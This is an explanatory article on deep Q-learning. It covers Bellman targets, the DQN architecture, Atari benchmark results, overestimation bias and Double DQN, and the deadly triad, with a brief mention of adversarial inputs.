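# The limits of deep Q-learning on long-horizon tasks and under adversarial inputs

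## How Q-learning learns without being told the right action

Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A neural network predicts how much reward each available action will eventually bring, called the action's Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The best-known version is the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind presented in 2013 and extended in 2015. It learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 video games from the screen image and the score.

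The method has two well-documented weaknesses. It does badly on many tasks with a long horizon, meaning many decisions between the start of the task and its end or its decisive reward. It is also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered on purpose to change how a trained system responds. The official US terminology, as the law firm Baker Botts summarises it, lists this practice under "evasion". For an agent that plays from the screen, the input is the screen image, and the alteration succeeds if the agent picks an action it would not otherwise have chosen.

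### Labels and rewards

Supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image recognition, uses a fixed set of examples, each labeled with the correct answer. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives the example of photographs labeled "dog" or "cat". The network produces an answer for a photograph, and the training program measures how far that answer is from the label. The program then slightly changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reduce the error. The labels stay the same throughout training, and the network's mistakes don't affect which photograph comes next.

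Nobody has written down the correct joystick movement for every screen that may come up in a video game. If an expert did, an agent trained on those examples could not become more skilled than the expert because, as Plaat remarks, a pupil in supervised learning can never learn more than the teacher's examples provide.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the difficulties of training a neural network on rewards instead of labels. A label would give the correct answer, but the agent gets only a single number, the reward, which is often sparse (zero at most steps), noisy and delayed. It can arrive thousands of steps after the action that led to it. When the agent wins a point at the end of a long rally, for example, the reward doesn't show which of the earlier movements won it. Researchers call working this out credit assignment.

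Most deep learning algorithms assume that each training example is independent of the one before, but successive frames of a game are nearly identical. Bista (2026) warns in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a network trained on them in order can overfit the latest stretch of play and forget earlier cases. The agent's behaviour also determines its training data. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers to move left and so collects most of its examples on the left-hand side. If its preference switches to the right, most of its new examples will come from there instead. Such a feedback loop can trap the network's weights in a poor solution or make them diverge (grow without limit).

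Another difference, and the oddest, is that the targets a Q-network trains towards depend on its own weights, so they move whenever training changes the weights. The equation that produces these targets is the reason for accepting them.

### From rewards to Q-values

A reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions and rewards. A state is the situation in which the agent must choose, an action is one of the moves available there, and the reward is the number the agent receives afterwards. In the Atari games, the reward is the change in score. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

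The agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. This discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, used γ = 0.99 for every game. Their agent chose an action on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, or fifteen times a second. At that rate, a reward 100 decisions away (just under seven seconds) counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and a reward 1,000 decisions away (a little over a minute) counts for about 0.004 per cent.

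With these terms the Q-value has an exact definition. Let r_t be the reward t steps from now, and G the discounted sum of all these rewards. The optimal Q-value of action a in state s is the largest G that any policy π can be expected to collect after taking a in s:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G \mid s,a \,\right], \qquad G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

An agent that knew these values would need no labels. In each state it would take the action with the highest one. The trouble is that the definition refers to the whole future, and the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, removes that trouble by relating each state only to the next:

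$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \mid s,a \,\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available in s′, and 𝔼 is the average over any randomness in the game. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning thus handles a reward delayed by a thousand steps through a thousand comparisons between neighbouring states.

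Q-learning itself, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the equation as a recipe for corrections. After each step the program changes the Q-value of the action just taken:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves towards y, the Bellman target, which takes the place of the label. Only the reward r comes from the game, and the rest of y comes from another of the agent's own predictions. Bootstrapping means training one prediction towards another in this way.

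The gap between y and the old Q-value is called the TD error (for temporal difference, because it compares predictions one step apart). The program can compute this error at every step, but it can't compute the value error, which is the gap between a Q-value and the true value, because the true value is unknown. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, note that training may settle at a point where the average update is zero but the values are still wrong.

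### No model and no look-ahead

The update rule uses the observed reward and next state. It does not use the rules of the game or learn which states follow from which actions, so Q-learning is called model-free. A method that has a model of these transitions, whether given or learned, can try out moves in the model before making them. The classic chess programs that Plaat describes do this with a search function that runs through possible continuations and an evaluation function that scores the resulting positions.

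DQN chooses actions using only its value estimates, without simulating future screens. For a given screen, the network computes one Q-value per action in a single pass, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Any plan the agent follows is implicit in these values. Along a good route, the action with the highest Q-value in each state is the one that leads to the next state on the route. This makes play fast, but there is no search that could catch a wrong value before it leads to a wrong move.

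Q-learning is also off-policy: it learns about one way of acting from data that another way of acting produced. Suppose an agent reaches a strong position, then makes a random exploratory move that loses the advantage. SARSA, a closely related on-policy method, builds its target from the action the agent took next, so the blunder lowers the value of the move that led to the strong position. Q-learning builds its target from the best action available in that position, whatever the agent did, because its Bellman target takes a "max" over actions. It can therefore also learn from old recordings. Plaat mentions medical data, which some earlier policy produced and nobody can now change, as a case where only off-policy methods work.

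### The loss, and why it can run away

A simple program can keep its Q-values in a table with one entry per state and action, but such tables soon become too large. Bista calculates that a robot with five actions and six state variables, each divided into 20 levels, needs 320 million entries. The input to DQN consists of 28,224 numbers, and the agent will rarely see the same input twice. DQN therefore replaces the table with a Q-network, a neural network with weights θ that takes a state and outputs one Q-value per action. What the network learns about one state then carries over to states that look similar.

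Training reduces the average squared TD error, which gives the DQN loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim U(D)}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

U(D) means that the program draws past steps uniformly at random from a store D, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. Otherwise, the formula is an ordinary supervised regression with the Bellman target in place of the label. The training step treats the target as a constant and adjusts only Q(s,a;θ).

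Without the two features, such training can fail. Suppose the network's value for state s is a single weight θ, and its value for the next state s′ is 2θ because the two states share that weight. With no reward and γ = 0.9, the target for s is 1.8θ, which exceeds θ whenever θ is positive. Each update on s then raises θ, which raises the target again, so the value grows without limit although the true value is 0. If s′ leads to the end of the game, updates on s′ would pull θ back down, but this correction is lost when the training sample contains s and leaves out s′. Bista, following the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, calls the combination of a shared approximation (such as a neural network), bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". DQN combines all three. The triad does not make failure certain, but it explains why DQN needs mechanisms beyond its loss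 function.

### The DQN algorithm step by step

The program starts by creating an empty replay memory, a Q-network with random weights, and a copy of that network. It then repeats the same cycle at every decision.

The cycle begins with an Atari frame of 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours. For each pixel, the program takes the maximum value from the current and previous frames, because some objects appear only in every other frame. It then keeps only the brightness and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. It stacks the four most recent pictures into one input because a single picture doesn't fully describe the state of the game, such as which way a ball is moving.

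This input passes through three convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns anywhere in the picture, and then a layer of 512 units. The output layer has one unit for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. An alternative design takes both the state and an action as input, but it needs a separate pass for every action.

With probability ε the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value, a rule known as ε-greedy. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then left it at 0.1, so one choice in ten remained random for the rest of training. The agent needs random actions because nobody tells it the right action, so it has to find out by trying others. This is a crude way to explore, because the random choices have no aim and do not build on one another. In research on adversarial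 attacks, ε instead means the largest change an attacker may make to each input value.

After each action, the program stores the input, the action, the reward and the next input as one record in the replay memory. The memory holds the latest million steps, about eighteen hours of play at fifteen decisions a second. For training, the program draws 32 records at random. These usually come from different moments of play, so they are less correlated than successive frames. They also come from many earlier versions of the agent. If the agent's preference flips from left to right, the memory still contains plenty of play on the left, and the mix of training data shifts gradually. The program can also use each record in many updates, so it learns more from the same amount of play. Because older weights produced the records, replay works only with an off-policy method, and in 2013 Mnih and colleagues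 gave this as their reason for choosing Q-learning.

Because steps are drawn from the memory at random, regardless of their importance, a rare rewarded step is no more likely to be selected than any step at which nothing happened. Both DQN papers acknowledge this limitation and suggest that favouring instructive steps might work better.

For each of the 32 records, the program computes the Bellman target, or uses just the reward if the game ended at that step, and changes the weights to bring the Q-value closer to it. It computes the target with the copy made at the start, called the target network. The copy's weights stay frozen while the Q-network trains, and every C updates (C is a setting) the program replaces them with the Q-network's current weights. Freezing the weights addresses the problem of moving targets. Between replacements, training is a fixed regression problem much like supervised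 learning, and an update that happens to raise the values of both s and s′ no longer raises the target immediately. The 2015 version of the algorithm added the separate target network, which the 2013 version lacked.

Mnih and colleagues write that the delay makes divergence much more unlikely, though a frozen copy does not rule it out. In the example with θ and 2θ, the value could grow by a factor of at most 1.8 between one copy and the next, but it would keep growing. The evidence that the two devices help is experimental. The 2015 team trained agents for 10 million frames with every combination of replay and the target network on or off, at three learning rates, and reported that disabling them harmed performance.

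During training, the program clips every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 so that the same learning rate suits games with very different scoring. As a result, the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one. The program also clips each TD error to between −1 and 1 to limit its influence. Training ran for 50 million frames per game, which the team equates to around 38 days of play.

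Replay and the target network are no longer the only way to keep deep Q-learning stable. Gallici and colleagues argue that a frozen target slows learning and that a large replay memory takes up space, so their method, PQN, uses neither. It plays many copies of a game in parallel, trains on the fresh steps from all of them, and adds LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a common range. According to *Hadamax Encoding*, a 2025 paper that builds on PQN, the target also blends observed rewards over several steps with the usual bootstrapped prediction. Gallici and colleagues prove that LayerNorm, together with a penalty on large weights, makes this type of learning converge even on off-policy data, though the proof does not establish that the final values are correct. They also report training up to 50 times faster than with traditional DQN.

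### A chain of three states

A small example shows how a late reward affects an early decision. The agent starts in state A, from which it can go forward to B and then to C. Going forward from C earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. The agent can also stop in any state, which ends the game with no reward. All Q-values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old value with the Bellman target. Suppose the agent walks the whole chain three times, and the program updates each state as the agent leaves it.

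| After pass | Forward from A | Forward from B | Forward from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, only C's value changes, to 1, because the updates for A and B use next-state values that are still zero. On the second pass, B's value becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, A's value becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct. From then on, the agent goes forward from A because 0.81 is more than 0, and it needs no representation of B, C or the reward at the end.

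During the first two passes, the TD error at A is zero because the predictions for A and B are both 0, even though the value error at A is 0.81. Monitoring only TD errors would therefore not reveal the error at A, where the agent makes its first decision. Updates also pass wrong values back along the chain in the same way that they pass back the reward.

The slowness comes from the order of the updates. If the program waits until the game is over and then works backwards from C, a single pass fills in all three values. *ReversedQ* (2026) makes this change to an existing method, arguing that updates in order of play pass on old estimates from earlier and probably worse attempts. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) compares backward updates with DQN's random drawing on a small task where the rewarded path also takes three moves. Backward updates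 found the best policy after 5 updates, while random drawing needed more than 40 to learn the path with near certainty.

The gap widens with the horizon. In the three-state chain, random sampling has to draw C, then B, then A, and each takes three draws on average. That makes nine updates, when three would be enough in the best order. A chain of 100 states would take 10,000 updates on average instead of 100. The target network adds further delay because, at least in a table, the reward can move back only one state between copies. A neural network may shorten the delay by carrying values over to similar states, but it can carry over errors too. Learning is also faster with an n-step return, a target that adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps. With n = 3, A would get its value of 0.81 on the first pass. But the target then depends on the actions the agent took, including the random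 ones.

This works only if the agent reaches the end of the chain at least once. If it always stops at A or B, every record in the replay memory has a reward of 0, and Q-values of 0 satisfy the Bellman equation on all of them. With those Q-values, the TD errors are 0 and training changes nothing, so the agent can get its first reward only if random actions happen to take it to the end of the chain.

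## The 2015 Atari agent: accurate values and a score of zero

In 1992 the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which combined a neural network with learning from rewards, reached the level of the best human players. Parr (2025) recounts in *DQN and Atari Games* that for about twenty years afterwards, many researchers tried to repeat that success in other domains and often got bad policies or diverging weights. Much of the field went back to linear methods, which compute a value by adding up weighted features of the situation. The 2015 DQN paper reversed that trend because one method with the same settings worked on dozens of games.

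### One set-up for 49 games

Mnih and colleagues used 49 Atari games that had published results for earlier methods. They trained a separate network on each game for 50 million frames, using the same network layout, learning algorithm and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). They chose the hyperparameters in an informal search on five of the games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), then applied them to the other 44. The set-up used only the screen, the score, the number of valid actions in each game and, during training, the number of lives left.

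Each trained agent then played its game 30 times, for up to five minutes (about 4,500 decisions) each time. The starting conditions varied and one action in twenty was random, which made it harder for an agent to score well by repeating a memorised sequence.

A professional games tester provided the yardstick. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes, without sound. A program that pressed buttons at random provided the bottom of the scale:

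$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{DQN score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Random play thus scores 0 per cent and the tester 100. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it scored above 75 per cent, the level that the team counted as broadly comparable with the tester. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2016) reprints the raw scores, which show DQN ahead of the tester on 23 games. The table gives the games at both ends of the range, with Pong and Seaquest from the middle.

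| Game | DQN | Tester | Random play | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 42,684 | 17,298 | 16,257 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 71.8 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 401.2 | 31.8 | 1.7 | 1,327% |
| Pong | 18.9 | 9.3 | −20.7 | 132% |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 20,182 | 68.4 | 26% |
| Asteroids | 1,629 | 13,157 | 719.1 | 7% |
| Frostbite | 328.3 | 4,335 | 65.2 | 6% |
| Gravitar | 306.7 | 2,672 | 173 | 5% |
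| Private Eye | 1,788 | 69,571 | 24.9 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The highest percentages are due in good part to the formula, which divides by the difference between the tester's score and the score from random play. In Video Pinball that difference was only 1,041 points, so DQN's raw score of about two and a half times the tester's comes out as twenty-five times. "Human level" also means the level of one person after two hours of practice, while the agent had the equivalent of 38 days.

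Long horizons don't explain every low score. DQN also scored poorly on Asteroids, which gives points for each rock the player shoots, and on Ms. Pac-Man, where it reached 13 per cent even though each dot earns points. Reward clipping may partly explain the Ms. Pac-Man score, since a dot and a captured ghost both count as 1 during training, although the ghost is worth far more points.

### What the predictions followed

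An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value can play well even when its Q-values are inaccurate, as long as the right action still has the highest one. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network predicts rewards correctly. Mnih and colleagues also examined the predictions directly, using short stretches of play from two games.

In Breakout, a ball bounces between a paddle and a wall of bricks, and every brick it hits disappears and earns points. While the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, the network predicted a value of about 17, with a small peak for each brick. The prediction rose to about 21 as the ball was about to break through to the top level, and to more than 23 once the ball was through. From there, the ball bounces around the upper part of the wall and clears many bricks without touching the paddle.

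These values are discounted counts of bricks, because clipping makes the reward for every brick 1. At γ = 0.99, hitting one brick every six decisions indefinitely would have a value of about 17. A value of 23 corresponds to a brick every four or five decisions. The value rose from 17 to 21 before the ball got through, and so before the agent had received any reward for the extra bricks.

The Pong example shows a rally in which only a few of the agent's decisions make much difference to who wins the point. As the ball moved towards the agent's paddle, the values of all actions were at first around 0.7 because there was still time to correct a wrong move. A moment later, the agent had to move up to reach the ball. The value of "up" stayed high, while the value of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 that the agent receives for losing the point. After the agent hit the ball, the expected reward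 kept rising until the ball reached the opponent's edge, when every action had a high value because the point was already won.

In both games the predictions moved in the right direction at the right moment, but showing that the predicted values were accurate would require comparing them with the rewards that followed. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that DQN substantially overestimated values in some Atari games.

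The team let the agent play Space Invaders for two hours of game time and recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer for every screen. They then used a technique called t-SNE to place each screen as a point on a flat map, with similar patterns of activity close together. As expected, screens that looked alike mostly landed near one another. Some screens that looked different also landed together when their expected rewards were similar. For example, the orange bunkers that shelter the player matter little near the end of a level, and screens from that stage lay close together with or without them.

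The predicted values on this map were high for screens full of enemy ships and for nearly empty screens, but lower for half-cleared ones. A nearly empty screen offers few points by itself, but clearing it brings a new wave of ships, so the network's prediction included points from beyond the current wave. When the team added 30 minutes of human play to the map, the human and agent screens formed similar structures and partly overlapped. The learned features therefore applied to at least some play that the agent had not produced.

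### What replay and the target network contributed

The shorter training runs in which Mnih and colleagues switched replay and the target network on and off give a measure of each device's contribution. The team tested each agent every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score, so the figures describe each version at its best. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, gives the results in rounded form:

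| Game | Linear network, both devices | Deep network, neither device | Deep network, target network only | Deep network, replay only | Deep network, both devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

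Without replay or a target network, the deep network scored 3 in Breakout, hardly better than random play. Replay made the larger difference in four of the five games, and Kumaran and Hassabis, two members of the DQN team, call it critical to the agent's success in their blog post *From Pixels to Actions* (2015). The exception was Seaquest, where the target network alone gave 1,003 points and replay alone gave 823. Using both gave 2,894 points, more than the sum of the two.

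Brunskill comments that a deep network alone sometimes scored lower than a linear one, as in Enduro (29 against 62). But according to the 2015 paper, the linear network in that comparison had both replay and a target network, and the deep network had neither. When both networks had replay and a target network, the deep network scored higher in all five games, with about 3 times the linear network's score in River Raid and about 100 times in Breakout.

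The Enduro score of 1,006 is also much higher than the 302 the fully trained agent scored in the main experiment. The shorter experiment had no five-minute limit, so the agent could drive for longer and score more points.

The experiment measured how well the two devices support learning in the five games, all of which give frequent rewards. None of the games required the agent to act for a long time before earning a reward.

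### The tunnel in Breakout and the zero in Montezuma's Revenge

The agent is best known for learning to tunnel through the wall in Breakout. It knocked out the bricks at one side so that the ball could slip behind the wall and destroy many bricks from the back. Mnih and colleagues call this a "relatively long-term strategy", and Kumaran and Hassabis count it among the agent's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies".

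Digging the tunnel requires less foresight than these descriptions suggest, because the agent gets a reward for every brick it breaks on the way. After clipping, a brick at the side is worth exactly as much as a brick in the middle, so the agent gives up little or no immediate reward by digging. The tunnel therefore differs from the strategy that Kumaran and Hassabis say a human player might work out, which gains points overall "at the expense of more immediate rewards".

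The agent also does not have to conceive of a tunnel before digging one. One plausible explanation is that balls happen to hit the same side several times and open a deep gap, and occasionally one gets through. The replay memory would store the burst of rewards that follows. Training would then raise the values of screens with a nearly finished gap and, one step further back each time, the values of shots that deepen it. In the three-state chain from A to C, only the last move earned a reward. Breakout is more like a chain in which every move earns a reward and the last earns extra, so the agent has a reason to go forward long before training has updated the values at the start to reflect the reward at the end. The ball also clears the extra bricks within seconds of breaking through, so their rewards keep much of their value after discounting.

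The tunnel is still evidence of credit assignment. The predicted value rose before the ball broke through, so training had linked an arrangement of bricks to a later benefit. The 2015 paper doesn't include a stricter test of foresight, such as a version of Breakout in which the bricks at the side were worth no points. An agent that still dug there would be giving up guaranteed points now for more points later.

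In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come only after a long series of correct moves. DQN scored 0, the same as random play, using the same algorithm and settings that had scored 401 points in Breakout. Mnih and colleagues wrote that games that need "more temporally extended planning strategies" remained a major challenge for all existing agents, and gave Montezuma's Revenge as the example. Nature Asia reports that Go-Explore, a later family of algorithms that records promising places and returns to them, outscored human players at the game.

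An agent can score 0 even when its network's predictions are accurate. If the network predicts 0 for every action, it correctly predicts the agent's own results, as in the three-state chain when the agent never reaches C. The predictions are wrong only as estimates of what a better player could score from the same screens.

DQN's scores varied more in Private Eye, its second-worst game. It averaged 1,788 points over 30 test games, with a standard deviation of 5,473, about three times the average. This suggests that it scored many points in a few games and almost none in most.

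### How close simple features came

Liang and colleagues asked how much of DQN's success depended on a deep network learning its own features for each game. They suspected that much of it came from assumptions built into the network's structure, which happen to suit Atari graphics. They noted that the convolutional layers can detect a pattern anywhere on the screen, the four stacked frames show movement, and the small filters are good at picking out the small objects in early video games.

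To test this idea, they wrote the same assumptions into a fixed list of yes-or-no features, in three stages. The first recorded the relative positions of colours, such as "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel". The second also compared the positions of colours on the current screen with those five frames earlier, to capture movement. The third replaced single pixels with blobs, connected patches of one colour that roughly correspond to objects. This final version, Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, most of which never occur in a given game. It has no hidden layers and calculates the value of an action by adding up the weights of the features present on the screen.

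In Pong, the best of the original linear benchmarks lost by about 19 points on average. The linear agent improved at each stage, winning by 10.9 points with relative positions, 18.9 with movement and 20.1 with blobs. DQN won by 18.9.

Across all 49 games, the comparison depends on which training run one picks. Liang and colleagues trained 24 agents per game on the same amount of play as DQN, and compared them with the single DQN run that the 2015 paper reported for each game:

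- On average, 41 per cent of the linear runs beat DQN's score. Two equally good methods would give about 50 per cent.
- The middle run of the 24 beat DQN on 21 games, and the best run on 32.
- The middle run passed 75 per cent of the tester's score on 20 games and the best run on 34, against 29 for DQN.

The best-run figures favor the linear method, since DQN had only one attempt per game. But DQN also had an advantage, because Mnih and colleagues tested the agent at intervals during training and reported results for the best set of weights, whereas Liang and colleagues used the final weights. In the game Up 'n Down, many of the linear agents improved steadily and then permanently lost most of their skill, and reporting results for their best weights would have hidden this collapse. Liang and colleagues judge their method to be competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall, which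 fits the numbers.

They also object that a single training run per game leaves the variation between runs unknown. The standard deviations in the 2015 paper describe 30 games played by one trained network, and another training run might produce a better or worse network. DQN beat the earlier methods on 43 games, but it had used far more training data, so those wins don't show how much the deep network itself contributed.

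Much of the improvement over those methods therefore seems to have come from more training and from general properties of the representation (relative position, movement and objects). The deep network still had advantages. It learned its features from pixels, while people designed Blob-PROST after studying DQN's structure. It also scored far higher in some games, with 57,997 points against an average of 1,228 in Star Gunner, and 401 against 47 in Breakout. Liang and colleagues point out that Breakout rewards a view of the whole screen, and that features comparing two objects at a time capture this poorly. For the tunnel, the deep network's ability to see the whole wall may have mattered more than any ability to plan ahead.

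In Montezuma's Revenge, all 24 linear agents scored above DQN's 0. They averaged 778 points, and the median agent scored 400 in every evaluation game. An agent that learns from the screen without a model or search can therefore score above zero in this game.

Liang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Rare rewards may give a deep network too weak a signal to learn both its features and a good policy, and random draws from the replay memory may seldom include the steps that matter. Their experiment cannot test either explanation on its own because the linear agents also learned by a different rule, SARSA(λ), which applies each TD error to a fading record of recent decisions as well as to the latest one. With the settings used, a decision's weight in that record halves about every six decisions. With SARSA(λ), a reward therefore immediately changes the values of the moves just before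 it, while DQN passes it back one step at a time.

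## Double DQN: checking predicted values against real scores

DQN's predictions in Breakout and Pong looked plausible, but they still need checking against real rewards. TD errors can't replace that check, because the Bellman equation determines the true values only if it holds for every state and action, and a replay memory contains a small fraction of them. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) therefore calls the Bellman error a poor replacement for value error. A direct test is to let the trained agent play, add up the discounted rewards it collects from each state onward, and compare the total with the prediction. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this for DQN, and they had a mathematical reason to expect the predictions to be too high.

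### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose a state offers two actions, both truly worth 0, and the estimate for each is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the Bellman target uses the higher of the two. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 only when both errors are negative, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 instead of the true value of 0.

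With more actions the excess grows. Let m actions all be worth 0, with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. One estimate is at most x with probability (1 + x)/2, so all m of them are at most x with that probability raised to the power m. The average of the highest estimate follows by integration:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q(s,a)\right] = \int_{-1}^{1} x\,\frac{m}{2}\left(\frac{1+x}{2}\right)^{m-1}dx = \frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

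This gives 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four, and 0.89 for eighteen, the most any Atari game offers. The effect is called overestimation bias.

Overestimation can occur without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds whatever the source of the errors, even if they are not independent. If m actions share the true value V, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have an average square of C, the highest estimate is at least V + √(C/(m − 1)). For four actions and C = 1/3, the highest estimate is at least a third of a point too high. The team also fitted a polynomial for each of ten equally good actions, using exact samples of a smooth curve. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true curve almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials, which passed through every sample, strayed further from the curve between samples and led to more overestimation.

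The bias is worst when the actions are close in value. If one action were worth 5 and the others 0, errors of at most 1 could not change which estimate was highest, and the maximum would be right on average. In Atari, the actions are usually close in value because a joystick movement lasting a fifteenth of a second seldom changes the outcome much. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement from Seaquest, where an agent's average Q-value was 15 and the average gap between its best and second-best actions was 0.04.

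Overestimating every state-action value by the same amount would do no harm, because the actions would keep the same ranking. Real errors differ across states and actions, and bootstrapping passes them back to earlier states.

### Predictions against returns

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN six times on each of six example games, using the 2015 settings. At regular intervals during training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest Q-value at each step. After training, they ran the best policy and averaged the actual discounted return from each state it visited. If the predictions had been unbiased, their average would have matched the average return by the end of training.

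DQN's predicted values were higher than its real scores in all 49 games tested, though by very different amounts. In Pong the excess was slight and the agent still played perfectly. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the predictions rose so far that they were plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores began to drop when the predictions started climbing.

That timing is suggestive, but off-policy learning with a neural network can be unstable for other reasons, and that instability might have caused both the rising values and the falling scores. A better test is to change only the part of the algorithm that causes the bias.

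### Choosing with one network, scoring with another

DQN's target network both picks the best next action and supplies its value, so an action that it overrates is also an action that it tends to pick. Double DQN splits the two jobs:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

The current network, with weights θ, selects the action with the highest estimated value (the "arg max"), and the target network, with the older weights θ⁻, estimates that action's value. In the example with two worthless actions, suppose a second, independent set of estimates scores the chosen action. The first set still favours an action whose error happens to be +1, but the second set's error for that action is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the score averages 0 and the bias is gone.

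One of the two networks in Double DQN is an old copy of the other, so they are not independent. Right after each copy is made, the networks are identical and the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning. The design is attractive because it needs no extra network and changes only one line of the algorithm.

That small change brought the predictions much closer to the returns and made learning in Asterix and Wizard of Wor far more stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues kept every other setting, including those chosen to suit DQN, so the result is good evidence that overestimation had caused much of the damage. The table gives normalised scores over 49 games.

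| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes of play, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| 5 minutes of play, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Up to 30 minutes from human positions, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Up to 30 minutes from human positions, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The median is a safer guide than the mean, because Video Pinball alone accounts for about 60 per cent of the mean's rise in the five-minute test. Its score went from 2,539 to 5,165 per cent. Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. Scores rose from 233 to 617 per cent in Road Runner and from 70 to 180 in Asterix, but fell from 63 to 21 in Centipede and from 32 to 8 in Venture. DQN's figures come from one training run per game, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

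In the longer test, each game began from one of 100 positions that a human expert had reached. DQN's median score was about half its median in the five-minute test, but the playing time and the human scores also differed. In Asterix, DQN scored 125 points, fewer than the 165 from random play, while Double DQN scored 5,285. The tuned version of Double DQN copied the target network a third as often and took fewer random actions, so its further gain is not due to lower bias alone.

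Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that finds no reward is accurate if it predicts none. Their algorithm trains two sets of Q-values and uses each to evaluate the actions chosen by the other. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and raised the interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of results) by 31 per cent.

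Using two completely separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true returns, but improved the score by only 23 per cent. When each network also had its own half of the replay memory, the estimates fell again and performance got much worse. Sharing layers and data makes the two networks' errors more alike, but evidently also helps the networks learn.

### How often the deadly triad strikes

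Values can also grow without bound when there is no maximum over actions. In the earlier example with values θ and 2θ, each state had only one action, and the growth came from the deadly triad of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. A table with a separate entry for each state would prevent this growth, as would targets made entirely of observed rewards.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) studied how often the triad does harm in practice. They trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, three times each. Because they clipped rewards to at most 1 and used γ = 0.99, no true value could exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. They called it "soft divergence" when an estimate went beyond 100.

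No run diverged without limit, though estimates often rose above a million early in training before falling back below 100. The team reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second adjustable weight, which made the values climb at first and then settle at the correct answer of 0.

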